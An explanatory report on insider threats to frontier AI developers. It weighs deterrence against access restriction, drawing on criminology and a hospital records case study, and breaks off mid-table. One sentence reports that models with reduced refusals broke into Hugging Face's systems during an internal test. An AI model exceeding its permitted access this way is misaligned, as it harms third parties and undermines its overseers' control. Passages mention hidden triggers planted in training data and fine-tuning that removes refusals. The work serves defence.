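# Deterrence and access restriction as protection against insider misuse of frontier AI models

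## Insiders, model weights and the two ways to stop misuse

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The public uses these models through an app or a programming interface, with filters meant to stop dangerous requests. Some people who work at the companies can run versions that nobody outside has seen, and a few can access the files that make up the model itself. Here, "insider" means an employee, contractor or executive who could use such authorised access to cause harm.

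A developer has broadly two ways to stop such a person. The first is deterrence, which means threatening penalties, such as dismissal or prison, in the hope that nobody will risk them. The second is to set up its systems so that very few people can do the harm, whatever they intend. The technical and procedural rules that decide who can do what are called the developer's access architecture.

### What a thief of weights gets

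A current AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, represented by a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The finished model is essentially a very large file of weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

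Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers set during training, avoids the cost of training it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training starts, and the computing power to run it. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

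An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not its weights, which for a frontier model run to terabytes. This size helps defenders, because a transfer that large is easier to notice and block.

Once a copy of a model's weights is out, nobody can get it back. The evidence comes from open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Hosting sites can take such a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this discourages casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep it or post it somewhere else. A stolen copy would be just as permanent. It would also lack most of the protections, because the filters run on the developer's servers and a thief can use further training to undo the model's trained refusal of dangerous requests.

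RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It pointed to a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so they evidently do not count those leaks as theft. Their finding is only mildly reassuring, because a government that stole a model would have every reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never find out.

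A stolen model loses value with time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so much of what the thief gains is a head start. This makes the theft of last year's weights somewhat less worrying, but it does little to reduce the concern about this year's.

### Why the models inside are more dangerous

An insider can cause harm without stealing a model, by using the models already on the company's machines, which are often more powerful than any on sale. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to the risk reports that new rules in California, New York and the EU call for, and it gives several reasons why internal models deserve separate attention.

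Staff get models before outsiders do. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before the public launch. Anthropic ran an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in-house from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It then released the model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. For the six weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's staff had a hacking tool that the people defending the software did not have, and outside researchers had no chance to look for problems with the model.

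Developers also have unrestricted models, which are internal versions trained or configured to comply without the usual refusals and filters. Developers often call them "helpful-only". To find out how much a model could help someone make a weapon, a tester needs a version that doesn't decline to answer. Anthropic, for instance, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols. But this version is also the most useful one for an insider who wants that help, and the insider needs no trick to get past the safeguards. In July 2026, with no malicious insider involved, OpenAI disclosed that models with reduced refusals, one of them unreleased, had broken into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face during an internal test.

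Delaney and colleagues argue that how much an insider gains from access to an internal model depends on how much more it helps a would-be attacker than public models do. The difference is greatest for a new model in its first weeks and for any version without refusals.

### Three harms

An insider can do three different things with this access, and each takes a different kind of permission.

Exfiltration, or copying the weights out of the company, requires the ability to read the weight files and a way to move terabytes past the company's boundary. Delaney and colleagues treat it separately because it ends the developer's control completely. The developer can no longer stop misuse of the copied model by closing accounts or updating filters.

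Using an internal model for a forbidden purpose requires much less access than stealing its weights. The insider only needs permission to send questions to the model, which many employees have for their daily work. The worst cases in the guide involve help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The developer can cut off the insider's access at any time, but it can't take back answers the insider has already received.

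Secretly altering a model requires write access to the training data, the training code, or the tests used to decide whether a model is fit for release. An insider could plant a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour when a certain phrase appears. Developers now use models to produce training material for later models, so a single alteration could pass down several generations, and Delaney and colleagues warn that such changes could compound and be hard to detect. A developer that finds the alteration can retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, but it has no comparable remedy for a stolen copy.

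There is little public evidence of this third harm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a training run by tampering with code. The account is third-hand, as it comes from Reuters citing a Chinese news source. If it is accurate, an intern had enough access to do serious damage.

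### Who the insiders are

The mildest kind of insider misuse comes from curious employees who don't intend any harm. They might open a project just to look at it, or ask an unrestricted model something alarming to see how it responds. They can have many opportunities to do this. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, anyone with access to the company's code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, including sensitive ones. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared repository does not contain model weights.

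Technology companies are more familiar with departing employees who take secrets with them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recounts that an American court convicted a former Google engineer who had taken thousands of pages of confidential AI material to help China, including chip designs and software for training advanced models. Prosecutors had alleged that the engineer wanted to start an AI company there. The engineer took documents rather than model weights, but the same pattern, in which a trusted person with legitimate access plans a new venture, would apply equally to weights.

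Other insiders act out of grievance or conviction. Someone who feels cheated by the company may want to damage it, and someone who believes that a model should belong to everyone, or should not exist, may be willing to go to prison for acting on that belief.

States can recruit insiders with money or coerce them, and *AI Security Priorities* also describes deceptive remote hiring, in which the new employee is working for somebody else from the start. In the most recent public case, which is still before the courts, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in October 2026 and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. AsiaOne also reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi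 royal who was recruiting for a new AI venture. He pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026. Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The allegations are unproven, and the alleged target was conversation rather than model weights.

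The last kind of insider is the executive who controls the rules. Delaney and colleagues write about employees and contractors, but an executive may be able to order an exception to an access limit, choose who reviews the logs, and decide whether anyone is punished. Even an honest executive decides how tight the controls are for everyone else. The people who spoke to Reuters said that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

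### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Means is whether the person has the skills and tools to do the harm and hide it. Motive is whether they are inclined to do it. Opportunity is whether the company's permissions, monitoring and other safeguards leave them a chance to do it undetected. Harm requires all three, so a developer that could reliably remove any one of them would be safe from insiders.

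Of means, motive and opportunity, means is the hardest to remove. An insider's means are their own skills plus whatever help the internal models provide. The developer hired its engineers for their skills, and it is working to make the models more capable every month. It could make its models refuse dangerous requests from staff as well as customers, but an unrestricted model lacks that protection by design. That leaves motive, which deterrence and vetting before hiring address, and opportunity, which access architecture addresses.

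Delaney and colleagues think that neither reducing insiders' motive nor limiting their opportunity is enough alone. They warn that even world-class personnel security, which addresses motive, cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. They add that controls on opportunity can fail in ways nobody foresaw, so developers should keep attacking their own defences to test them. They also want developers to assume that an insider may have help from an intelligence service, and they note that leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against such insiders.

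The three factors also influence each other. A person with a strong motive can look for an opportunity by requesting access, asking for a transfer or persuading a colleague to help. A permission system that stops people who are merely curious may be much less effective against someone who has a year to plan.

Detection both limits opportunity and deters misuse. The guide lists logging and the search for unusual activity under opportunity, which makes sense because an alarm can interrupt a transfer before it finishes. But deterrence also depends heavily on detection, since a ten-year sentence means little to somebody who is confident that nobody will notice.

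### What each strategy costs

The main attraction of penalties is that they don't interfere with honest work, so a researcher who never intends to steal anything can go years without thinking about them. Penalties can also cover acts that nobody foresaw when setting up access permissions.

Threats of punishment work only by changing the insider's own calculation. A curious employee may not think of a quick look as an offence. Someone whose family is being threatened by a foreign government already faces a worse penalty from that government. Some insiders may expect to be out of reach before they are caught. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' allegations that the engineer was preparing to leave the United States, and that his wife and infant son had already flown to Saudi Arabia on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official.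 Punishing someone afterwards does not bring the weights back, so the threat has to work beforehand. Criminologists have studied for decades how often threats do.

Access limits don't depend on what the insider thinks. A person without permission to read the weights can't copy them, whether the motive is greed, fear or curiosity.

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers see the OpenAI arrest as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

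Extra layers of security can delay research. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by AsiaOne, wrote that AI leaders in such close competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Security work also takes people away from other work. One source said that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to it. No set of permissions fits every task, so people need exceptions. Each exception is a way around the restrictions, and the person who grants it is also an insider.

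However, unrestricted access has become riskier. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search through that much code.

How much a restriction slows legitimate work also depends on what it covers. Most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the full weights, as RAND points out, so a strict limit on copying them might barely affect most researchers. Limits on access to unrestricted models are likely to be more disruptive, because safety testers need to ask those models the same questions a misuser would ask.

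Hospitals have faced a similar choice between deterring misuse and restricting access for much longer than AI companies have. Their staff can open many records that they are forbidden to read without need, because strict limits would be dangerous in an emergency. The computer system logs who opened which record, so researchers can measure what happens when a hospital punishes, warns or restricts its staff. However, a nurse who looks up a neighbour is much more like a curious engineer than a recruited spy, which limits how far the results apply to AI companies.

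## Estimating how far a threatened penalty deters

An organisation that relies on penalties needs some idea of how much misuse they will prevent. Criminologists describe a threatened penalty by its certainty (the probability that an offender will suffer it), severity (how heavy it is) and celerity (how quickly it follows the offence). Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence* traces these ideas to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, who founded deterrence theory in the eighteenth century. Beccaria thought that a moderate but certain punishment would make a stronger impression than a cruel one that people might escape. That is still the usual view among criminologists, although the standard economic model of crime gives no particular reason to hold it.

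### Becker's model

The model comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which treats crime as a choice based on costs and benefits. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, compare the choice to buying a lottery ticket. The offender might be caught, and commits the crime if the gamble looks better on average than staying honest.

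In the simplest version, the offence brings a gain G, which the offender keeps even after getting caught. The penalty has a weight S, measured in the same units as the gain, and p is the probability of punishment. With probability p the offender ends up with G − S, and with probability 1 − p with G. The average is G − pS. If staying honest brings nothing either way, the person offends when

G > p × S.

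The example starts with a gain of 10, a 2 percent chance of punishment and a penalty that weighs 100. The table shows what happens when the penalty or the chance of punishment goes up.

| Gain (G) | Chance of punishment (p) | Weight of penalty (S) | Expected penalty (p × S) | Does the person offend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.02 | 200 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | No |
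| 10 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | No |

A tenfold increase in the penalty works as well as a tenfold increase in the chance of punishment, to 0.2, as the last row shows. Doubling the penalty fails because it is a much smaller change. Someone who is risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome, responds equally to a doubling of p and a doubling of S. The economist Gordon Tullock, quoted in *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, asked why a criminal should care whether the threat is a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years.

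When two penalties have the same expected length, people who are not risk-neutral will find one worse than the other. A small chance of ten years in prison deters a risk-averse person more than a larger chance of a shorter sentence, and the reverse holds for a person who enjoys gambling. Durlauf and Nagin explain that if offenders are risk-averse, Becker's model leads to a policy of catching few people and imprisoning them for a long time, which also saves money on police. Becker knew that people with experience of the courts believed certainty deters more than severity, but in his model this is true only if criminals like risk.

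If getting caught also means losing the gain, raising the chance of getting caught deters slightly more than raising the penalty by the same proportion. The person then offends when (1 − p)G is greater than pS. Starting from the first row of the table, doubling S leaves an average profit of 5.8, and doubling p leaves 5.6. The difference grows with the size of the gain. For example, if an alarm stops a transfer of model weights halfway, the thief faces a penalty and has nothing to sell.

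The model leaves out celerity, the speed with which punishment follows an offense. Nagin notes that its effect is unclear even in theory, because everyone would rather pay a fine later but some people would rather get a prison sentence over with. Researchers have also found it hard to measure. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tom Tyler (2024) ranks celerity between certainty and severity in importance, but its place in that ranking rests on much less research than theirs.

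### Why certainty might matter more

If the certainty of punishment does matter more than its severity, the simple formula must leave out something that explains why. *General Deterrence* (2021), a handbook chapter, considers explanations from behavioural economics and psychology.

One possible reason why longer sentences may add little deterrence is that people care less about the distant future. Suppose each year in prison weighs a tenth less than the year before. A ten-year sentence then weighs as much as about 6.5 years at full weight, and a twenty-year sentence as much as about 8.8. Doubling the sentence therefore increases its weight by only about 35 percent, whereas doubling the chance of punishment still doubles the expected penalty.

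Many losses also begin with exposure, before any court has acted. Nagin lists the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing, and he thinks these informal losses may far exceed the formal penalties. Suppose that 60 of the 100 units of penalty in the example are a lost job and reputation, and 40 are prison. Doubling the prison term raises the total penalty to 140 and the expected penalty from 2 to 2.8. Doubling the chance of exposure instead raises the expected penalty to 4, if everyone exposed also goes to prison. An AI engineer could lose a job and the trust of most other employers in a small industry within days of an alert, even if prosecutors later bring no charges.

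In *Comprehensive Deterrence Theory* (2025), the criminologists Mears and Stafford argue that when a sentence costs someone their job and friends, those losses are part of the legal punishment rather than separate from it. Under this definition, a professional's penalty looks severe even when the prison term is short, but a legislature that lengthens the term still changes only one part of the total penalty.

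Misjudged risk is a third possibility. Tyler points out that people respond to the risk they perceive, which is often far from the real one. In research he describes on drunk driving, a well-publicised police crackdown reduced offences until drivers realised that the chance of getting caught was still low. A longer sentence also can't deter someone who hasn't heard of it, and criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes, according to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US National Institute of Justice.

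People may also treat a small risk as no risk. Tyler cites an estimate by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that a risk has little or no effect on behaviour until it reaches about 30 percent. If that is even roughly right, the worked example is too optimistic, because a p of 0.2 would still deter few people or none. Doubling the penalty at a p of 0.02 would also have little or no effect.

A heavier penalty can lower the chance that anyone imposes it. A worker who notices something odd may keep quiet if a report could send a colleague to prison for twenty years, and a manager may prefer a private warning. If doubling S to 200 halves p to 0.01, the expected penalty stays at 2 and the company gains nothing. Ernest van den Haag, also quoted in *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, wrote that eighteenth-century courts applied the extreme penalties of the time haphazardly,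 perhaps because they were so extreme. Tyler adds that people are more willing to report crimes to authorities they regard as legitimate, and that legitimacy depends mostly on whether the authorities follow fair procedures. Any estimate of how much reporting a harsh policy would suppress at an AI company is a guess, but a developer relies on colleagues to notice things that the logs miss.

### What studies of prison and police found

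Nagin's 2013 review for economists, *Deterrence*, found that increasing police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest effect. In a later review, he singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing.

The strongest evidence that severe penalties deter comes from California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions to people who had one and had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time already served. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower in the group facing a third strike. It took a threat of decades in prison to produce that reduction, and the researchers concluded that the cost of imprisonment probably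 far exceeded the benefit.

Other increases in severity had no measurable effect on offending. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied criminal records in Florida, where offenders face adult courts and much heavier penalties from their eighteenth birthday. If severity deterred them, offending should have dropped abruptly at that age. The estimated drop was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using a national survey, Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men noticed the change. On average, they thought the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they reported committing fewer crimes. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, also had no apparent effect.

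The fifth study, by David Weisburd and colleagues, was a randomised trial of ways to make people pay their fines. It found that an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells". The threatened penalty was both highly certain and unpleasant, and Nagin uses the study as a reminder that certain detection deters nobody unless something unpleasant follows. He concludes that the first weeks or months of a threatened sentence probably have a substantial effect and that extra years on a long one add little.

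The evidence on policing is stronger, partly because some of it comes from events unrelated to ordinary crime. After the July 2005 bombings, police deployment in central London rose by over 30 percent for six weeks, according to the 2008 working paper by Draca, Machin and Witt. Crime fell there relative to outer London. The published version, *Panic on the streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2011), estimates that a 10 percent increase in policing reduces crime by 3 to 4 percent. At that rate, the London reinforcements would have cut crime by about a tenth.

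Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd tested police patrols directly by roughly doubling them at a random selection of "hot spots", small areas with a great deal of crime. Total calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent compared with the other hot spots. Seven of the nine hot-spot evaluations in a later review found significant reductions, and there was no sign that crime had simply moved nearby.

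These results led Nagin to refine the usual claim about certainty. The probability of punishment is the product of the probabilities of apprehension, prosecution, conviction and sentence. Almost all the evidence concerns the first, so Nagin thinks it is the certainty of apprehension that deters people. NIJ adds that there is no evidence that a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment after arrest increases deterrence. This distinction matters for an employer because better detection makes apprehension more likely, while a promise to prosecute every offender concerns only what happens afterward.

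The policing studies don't show that every kind of detection deters, however. Police catch offenders after a crime, and they also prevent crimes by being visible. Nagin thinks most of the deterrence comes from their visibility. Better investigations and faster responses to calls have not clearly raised the chance of capture. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Stealing model weights or misusing an internal model resembles fraud more than robbery, because the offender has legitimate access and there is no visible patrol. The nearest equivalent of a visible officer would be a control that the insider notices at the moment of access.

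### How far to trust the ranking

*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* criticizes the statistics behind the view that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Many older studies compared American states, measuring certainty as arrests divided by offences and testing whether higher certainty went with a lower crime rate. But the crime rate is offences divided by population, so both measures use the same count of offences, and any error in that count pushes them in opposite directions. If police in one state record too many burglaries, its crime rate looks higher and its arrest rate lower, and weak enforcement appears to have caused the crime. Severity, measured as months served, isn't calculated from the offence count, so these errors don't exaggerate its apparent effect in the same way.

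The paper then reanalyses data on 32 states in 1970. In the original model, a 1 percent rise in the arrest rate for robbery goes with a 1.9 percent fall in the robbery rate, while a 1 percent rise in time served goes with a 0.7 percent fall. After splitting the ratios into separate counts of arrests, convictions and offences, the paper finds no significant effect of arrests or convictions. Only time served still has a significant effect, with a 1 percent rise going with a fall of about 0.4 percent in robbery and 0.3 percent in burglary.

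The criticism of the older studies is sound, and Durlauf and Nagin make much the same one. The reanalysis is less convincing. It uses the number of offences to help explain the number of offences per person, which leaves little for arrests to explain. It also covers only one year and a few dozen states. Longer sentences can reduce crime by keeping offenders locked up, even if they deter no one. The objection doesn't apply to the London and hot-spot studies, which don't depend on arrest ratios. Those studies show that policing works, but they don't show that increasing the certainty of punishment deters more than an equal increase in its severity, which very few studies have tested.

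Mears and Stafford (2026) make a broader criticism in an article also titled *Deterrence*. They write that little is known about when, or how far, legal sanctions deter. Every punishment has some degree of certainty, severity and celerity (speed), and they complain that researchers usually study one at a time. A study of longer sentences measures their effect only at the level of certainty in that place. Severity might begin to matter once certainty passes a threshold, and such a study would miss this.

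Even in Becker's formula, a harsher penalty adds more to the expected penalty when punishment is more likely. Adding 100 to S raises the expected penalty by 2 when p is 0.02 and by 20 when p is 0.2. In the 1970 data, police cleared about 20 percent of burglaries and around 5 percent of burglary arrests led to conviction, which multiplies to roughly one conviction per hundred reported burglaries. At that rate, even a very large increase in sentences adds little to the expected penalty, so a risk-neutral burglar would respond only weakly. The trial with unpaid fines is also consistent with the formula, since the threat of jail was nearly certain and a short stay was enough. Harsher penalties may therefore deter more in an organisation that catches most offenders than studies of street crime suggest.

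Mears and Stafford propose a replacement theory with eight elements, including the rewards of obeying the law. Its main prediction is that a sanction's deterrent effect varies with how all eight combine. That is plausible, but nobody can use it to predict how an engineer will respond to a new policy until researchers have tested particular combinations. Nagin also thinks the effect varies, and an earlier version of NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* quotes him as saying that deterrent effects "range from none to seemingly very large".

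The people in these studies may also respond to penalties differently from insiders at AI companies. Two of the five prison studies followed people around the age of majority, and one followed people with serious criminal records. A well-paid engineer has more to lose than most of them and may be more used to planning years ahead, which would make long sentences more frightening. The possible gain is also much larger, given what a leading model costs to train. Mears and Stafford note in their book that research on deterrence has neglected white-collar crime.

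The limited evidence on white-collar offences suggests that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Travis Pratt and colleagues found this pattern, especially for fraud, tax violations and breaches of regulations, according to Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019) in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*. This makes sense if professionals mainly fear losing their careers and reputations when an offence comes to light, and worry less about the length of the sentence.

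### What employees say about penalties

Kuo and colleagues looked for the same pattern among staff at a Taiwanese medical centre with nearly 1,200 beds, where about 2,900 people had permission to open electronic patient records. Between February and April 2015, they gave 350 questionnaires to departments willing to take part and got 303 usable ones back. Staff rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with statements about penalties, computer monitoring and their own intention to follow the privacy policy.

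Both parts of the threat, certainty and severity, predicted intention to comply. With the other factors held constant, staff who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived certainty scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on intention. The figure was 0.16 for severity and 0.41 for monitoring. Certainty made less difference among staff who thought the hospital monitored them closely. That would make sense if monitoring and certainty are partly the same thing, since people who feel watched already expect to get caught.

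The ranking of certainty over severity is less reliable than those figures make it look. One of the statements meant to measure severity was "My hospital disciplines employees who break EMR [electronic medical record] privacy rules", but whether a hospital punishes people is much closer to certainty. The two scores also had a correlation of 0.71, so staff who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, and the survey can't separate the two well.

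A larger body of workplace research also finds that compliance is more strongly correlated with the certainty of sanctions than with their severity, but the gap is smaller. A meta-analysis of 35 studies of information-security rules, with 10,547 respondents, found a correlation with compliance of 0.33 for the certainty of formal sanctions and 0.29 for their severity, with overlapping margins of error. Squaring these correlations shows that certainty alone could account for about 11 percent of the variation in compliance, and severity alone for about 8 percent. Informal sanctions, such as losing the respect of managers and colleagues, had correlations of about the same size. The speed of sanctions had the lowest correlation, 0.22, based on only four studies.

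Two of the subgroup comparisons matter for AI companies. The correlation for severity was 0.40 in studies of malicious or partly malicious acts, such as unauthorised access, and 0.24 in studies of acts without malice, such as wasting time online. The correlation for certainty did not differ significantly between the two groups. The severity of a penalty may therefore matter more to malicious offenders, although only one of the studies dealt with a fully malicious act. The correlation for certainty did vary with national culture. It was 0.56 in countries where people more readily accept unequal power, including Taiwan, and 0.29 in countries such as the United States. The Taiwanese survey may therefore overstate the deterrent effect an American employer could expect.

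Almost all of this research measures what people say they would do. Someone filling in a questionnaire at work has good reason to agree with "I intend to continue complying with EMR privacy policy in the future", even if the survey is anonymous, and Kuo and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A person planning a theft has even more reason to agree. Serious misuse is also rare, so a sample of 303 may not include anyone who would ever attempt it, in which case the answers only measure how strongly honest people intend to comply.

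Causation could also run the other way. An employee who respects the rules may assume that the hospital enforces them, and one who has already peeked at a record and heard nothing may conclude that it doesn't. Either would produce a correlation between perceived certainty and compliance without any deterrence. The questionnaire also doesn't reproduce the moment of temptation, when a neighbour's name appears on the screen and the employee may not think of the penalty. The meta-analysis found no substantial difference between studies using hypothetical scenarios and studies asking about people's real situations, but both kinds rely on self-reports. A trial of warning emails to hospital staff avoided this problem by using access logs.

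Studies usually find only a weak correlation between perceived risk of punishment and reported offences. Tyler cites research on drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. He also cites his own work with Steven Blader on employees, whose compliance with rules depended on rewards as well as sanctions. He argues that believing an authority is legitimate influences people more than the risk of punishment does. Threats that people see as unfair can undermine that belief. A developer that punishes leaks harshly while ignoring staff complaints about security could therefore lose some of its staff's voluntary compliance.

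### The people whom penalties reach least

The insiders who worry AI developers most are often the ones for whom some part of the formula breaks down.

Some insiders expect not to get caught. If a person believes that p is zero, pS is zero however heavy the penalty. An engineer who helped build the logging system may have good grounds for that belief, and so may an executive who chooses who reviews the logs. Others are merely overconfident, and a company can change their minds by showing that it detects misuse. Announcing a heavier penalty would not.

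An insider who can flee may accept that the company will discover the theft. In Becker's model, p is the chance of punishment, which can be low even when detection is likely, because a thief identified the next morning may already be in a country that won't extradite them. They would still lose their job and perhaps their home, but they would escape the long prison sentence. For the threat of prison to deter such an insider, the company has to be able to detect the theft before they leave the country.

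People who act from conviction may understand the risk and accept it. Tyler reports that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary but not for expressive ones, and that weighing costs and benefits is usually not central to terrorism. He warns that the research on terrorism is not well developed. An employee who leaks a model on principle is very different from a terrorist, but a similar calculation applies. Courts can impose only so much punishment. If someone counts the worst possible penalty as a loss of 1,000 and believes that releasing the model's weights would do good worth 2,000, they will go ahead even if punishment is certain. Tyler emphasises perceived injustice as a cause of radicalisation, which suggests that fair treatment might do more than threats to prevent such a leak.

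A foreign state can change every term in the formula for an insider who works for it. It can raise the gain with money, lower the chance of punishment with training and a route out of the country, and reduce the weight of the penalty by looking after the insider's family. It can also threaten the insider. Becker's simple version assumes no penalty for staying honest, but if the foreign government imposes a penalty K for refusing, the insider offends when G + K exceeds pS. An insider who gains nothing from the theft, but faces an expected penalty of 20 from the courts for stealing and 50 from the foreign government for refusing, will steal the weights.

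## What happened when hospitals punished staff for reading records

Disciplinary cases show how some hospital staff behave, whereas the surveys measured what staff say about penalties. Over the past two decades, hospitals in Britain and the United States have dismissed dozens of employees for reading the records of famous or newsworthy patients. In 2026 the head of the National Health Service (NHS) in England threatened its whole workforce with dismissal and prosecution. Many of the dismissed employees, like AI engineers, had careers and reputations to lose.

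### The offence and its penalties

Staff commit the offence when they open a patient's record with no work reason, even if they don't copy anything or tell anyone. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records* (2026) defines the offence to include opening records out of "personal or professional curiosity" and opening one's own record or that of a friend or relative.

Staff who have never treated a patient can still have a proper reason to open that patient's record. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals* lists answering a complaint, investigating a safety problem and responding to legal action among its examples. The access log therefore shows who opened a record, but often not whether they had a good reason.

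In Britain the employer usually acts first, with a written warning, a final written warning or dismissal. Doctors and nurses also answer to a professional regulator, which can restrict, suspend or end their right to practise. Health care assistants have no such regulator, but the RCN, the nurses' union, warns that they can still face disciplinary action.

Prosecutors can use two main laws. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to obtain personal data unlawfully, but the only punishment is a fine, and the Act applies only to living people's data. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised access to information on a computer and carries up to two years in prison.

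American law sets harsher penalties. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law of 1996, a person who knowingly obtains someone's health information without authority faces up to a year in prison and a $50,000 fine. The maximum rises to ten years and $250,000 if they meant to sell the information, profit from it or do harm with it. HIPAA also requires hospitals to discipline staff who break the privacy rules, but lets each hospital choose the penalty. State boards can also take away a nurse's or doctor's licence.

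Offenders can receive a much lighter penalty than the maximum. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, cautioned a British healthcare worker instead of prosecuting them for trying to sell the Princess of Wales's medical records (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident*). A caution is a formal warning without a trial.

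### The Nottingham case

On 13 June 2023, Valdo Calocane killed two students, Barnaby Webber and Grace O'Malley-Kumar, and a caretaker, Ian Coates, in Nottingham, England. He seriously injured three other people. The emergency department of the Queen's Medical Centre received all six victims. The hospital belongs to Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust, a public body with about 19,000 staff.

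Manjeet Shehmar, the trust's medical director, later told a public inquiry that the trust had taken no special steps to protect the victims' records and had relied on its ordinary rules and access controls. According to the *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026), it had also run a staff campaign about unauthorised access in 2022, after earlier concerns. The trust had therefore given staff at least one general warning before they looked at the victims' records, though this was several months before the attacks.

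Nobody at Nottingham University Hospitals noticed a problem for almost sixteen months. Then a solicitor for the bereaved families asked a neighbouring mental health trust who had opened the records. Some of that trust's employees also worked at the Queen's Medical Centre, so in October 2024 it passed the question to the hospital trust, which searched its logs and found accesses it could not readily explain. All of them took place in the twenty months between the attacks and the audits of February 2025.

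The trust did not check the survivors' records until solicitors for two of them raised the matter in March 2025. Emma Webber, Barnaby's mother, said the trust deserved no credit. "This was uncovered because we insisted", she told Sky News, according to kmfm's *Eleven NHS staff sacked for accessing medical records of Nottingham attack victims*.

Early headlines, such as Healthcare Management's *Over 90 hospital staff accessed Nottingham attack victims' records*, included staff who had opened the files as part of their jobs. The *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026) separates those staff from the rest. The first audits found that 98 people had opened the dead victims' records. Managers asked for an explanation wherever the reason wasn't clear, and a review group accepted that 50 people had a legitimate reason. Outside consultants formally investigated the other 48 and found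 that nine had no case to answer. The remaining 39 made up 40 percent of those who had opened the records, although four of their investigations were still unfinished in February 2026.

An independent barrister reviewed the 50 early clearances and saw no reason to reopen any. One person had opened a record for teaching. The barrister thought they had acted in good faith, but the trust told the team not to do it again. O'Malley-Kumar's father worried that staff might be inventing justifications afterwards. An AI company would have the same difficulty judging an engineer's claim that a strange request to an unrestricted model was part of a safety test.

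The first audits also missed people. The trust ran 455 computer systems but had searched only the five that every specialty used, and not all parts of those. In October 2025 it decided to audit those five again in full and to add four more. The *Third Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026) describes the situation in May 2026.

| Records opened | Audit | People identified | Access accepted as legitimate at first review | Sent to formal investigation | Still under first review |
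|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead victims | First | 98 | 50 | 48 | 0 |
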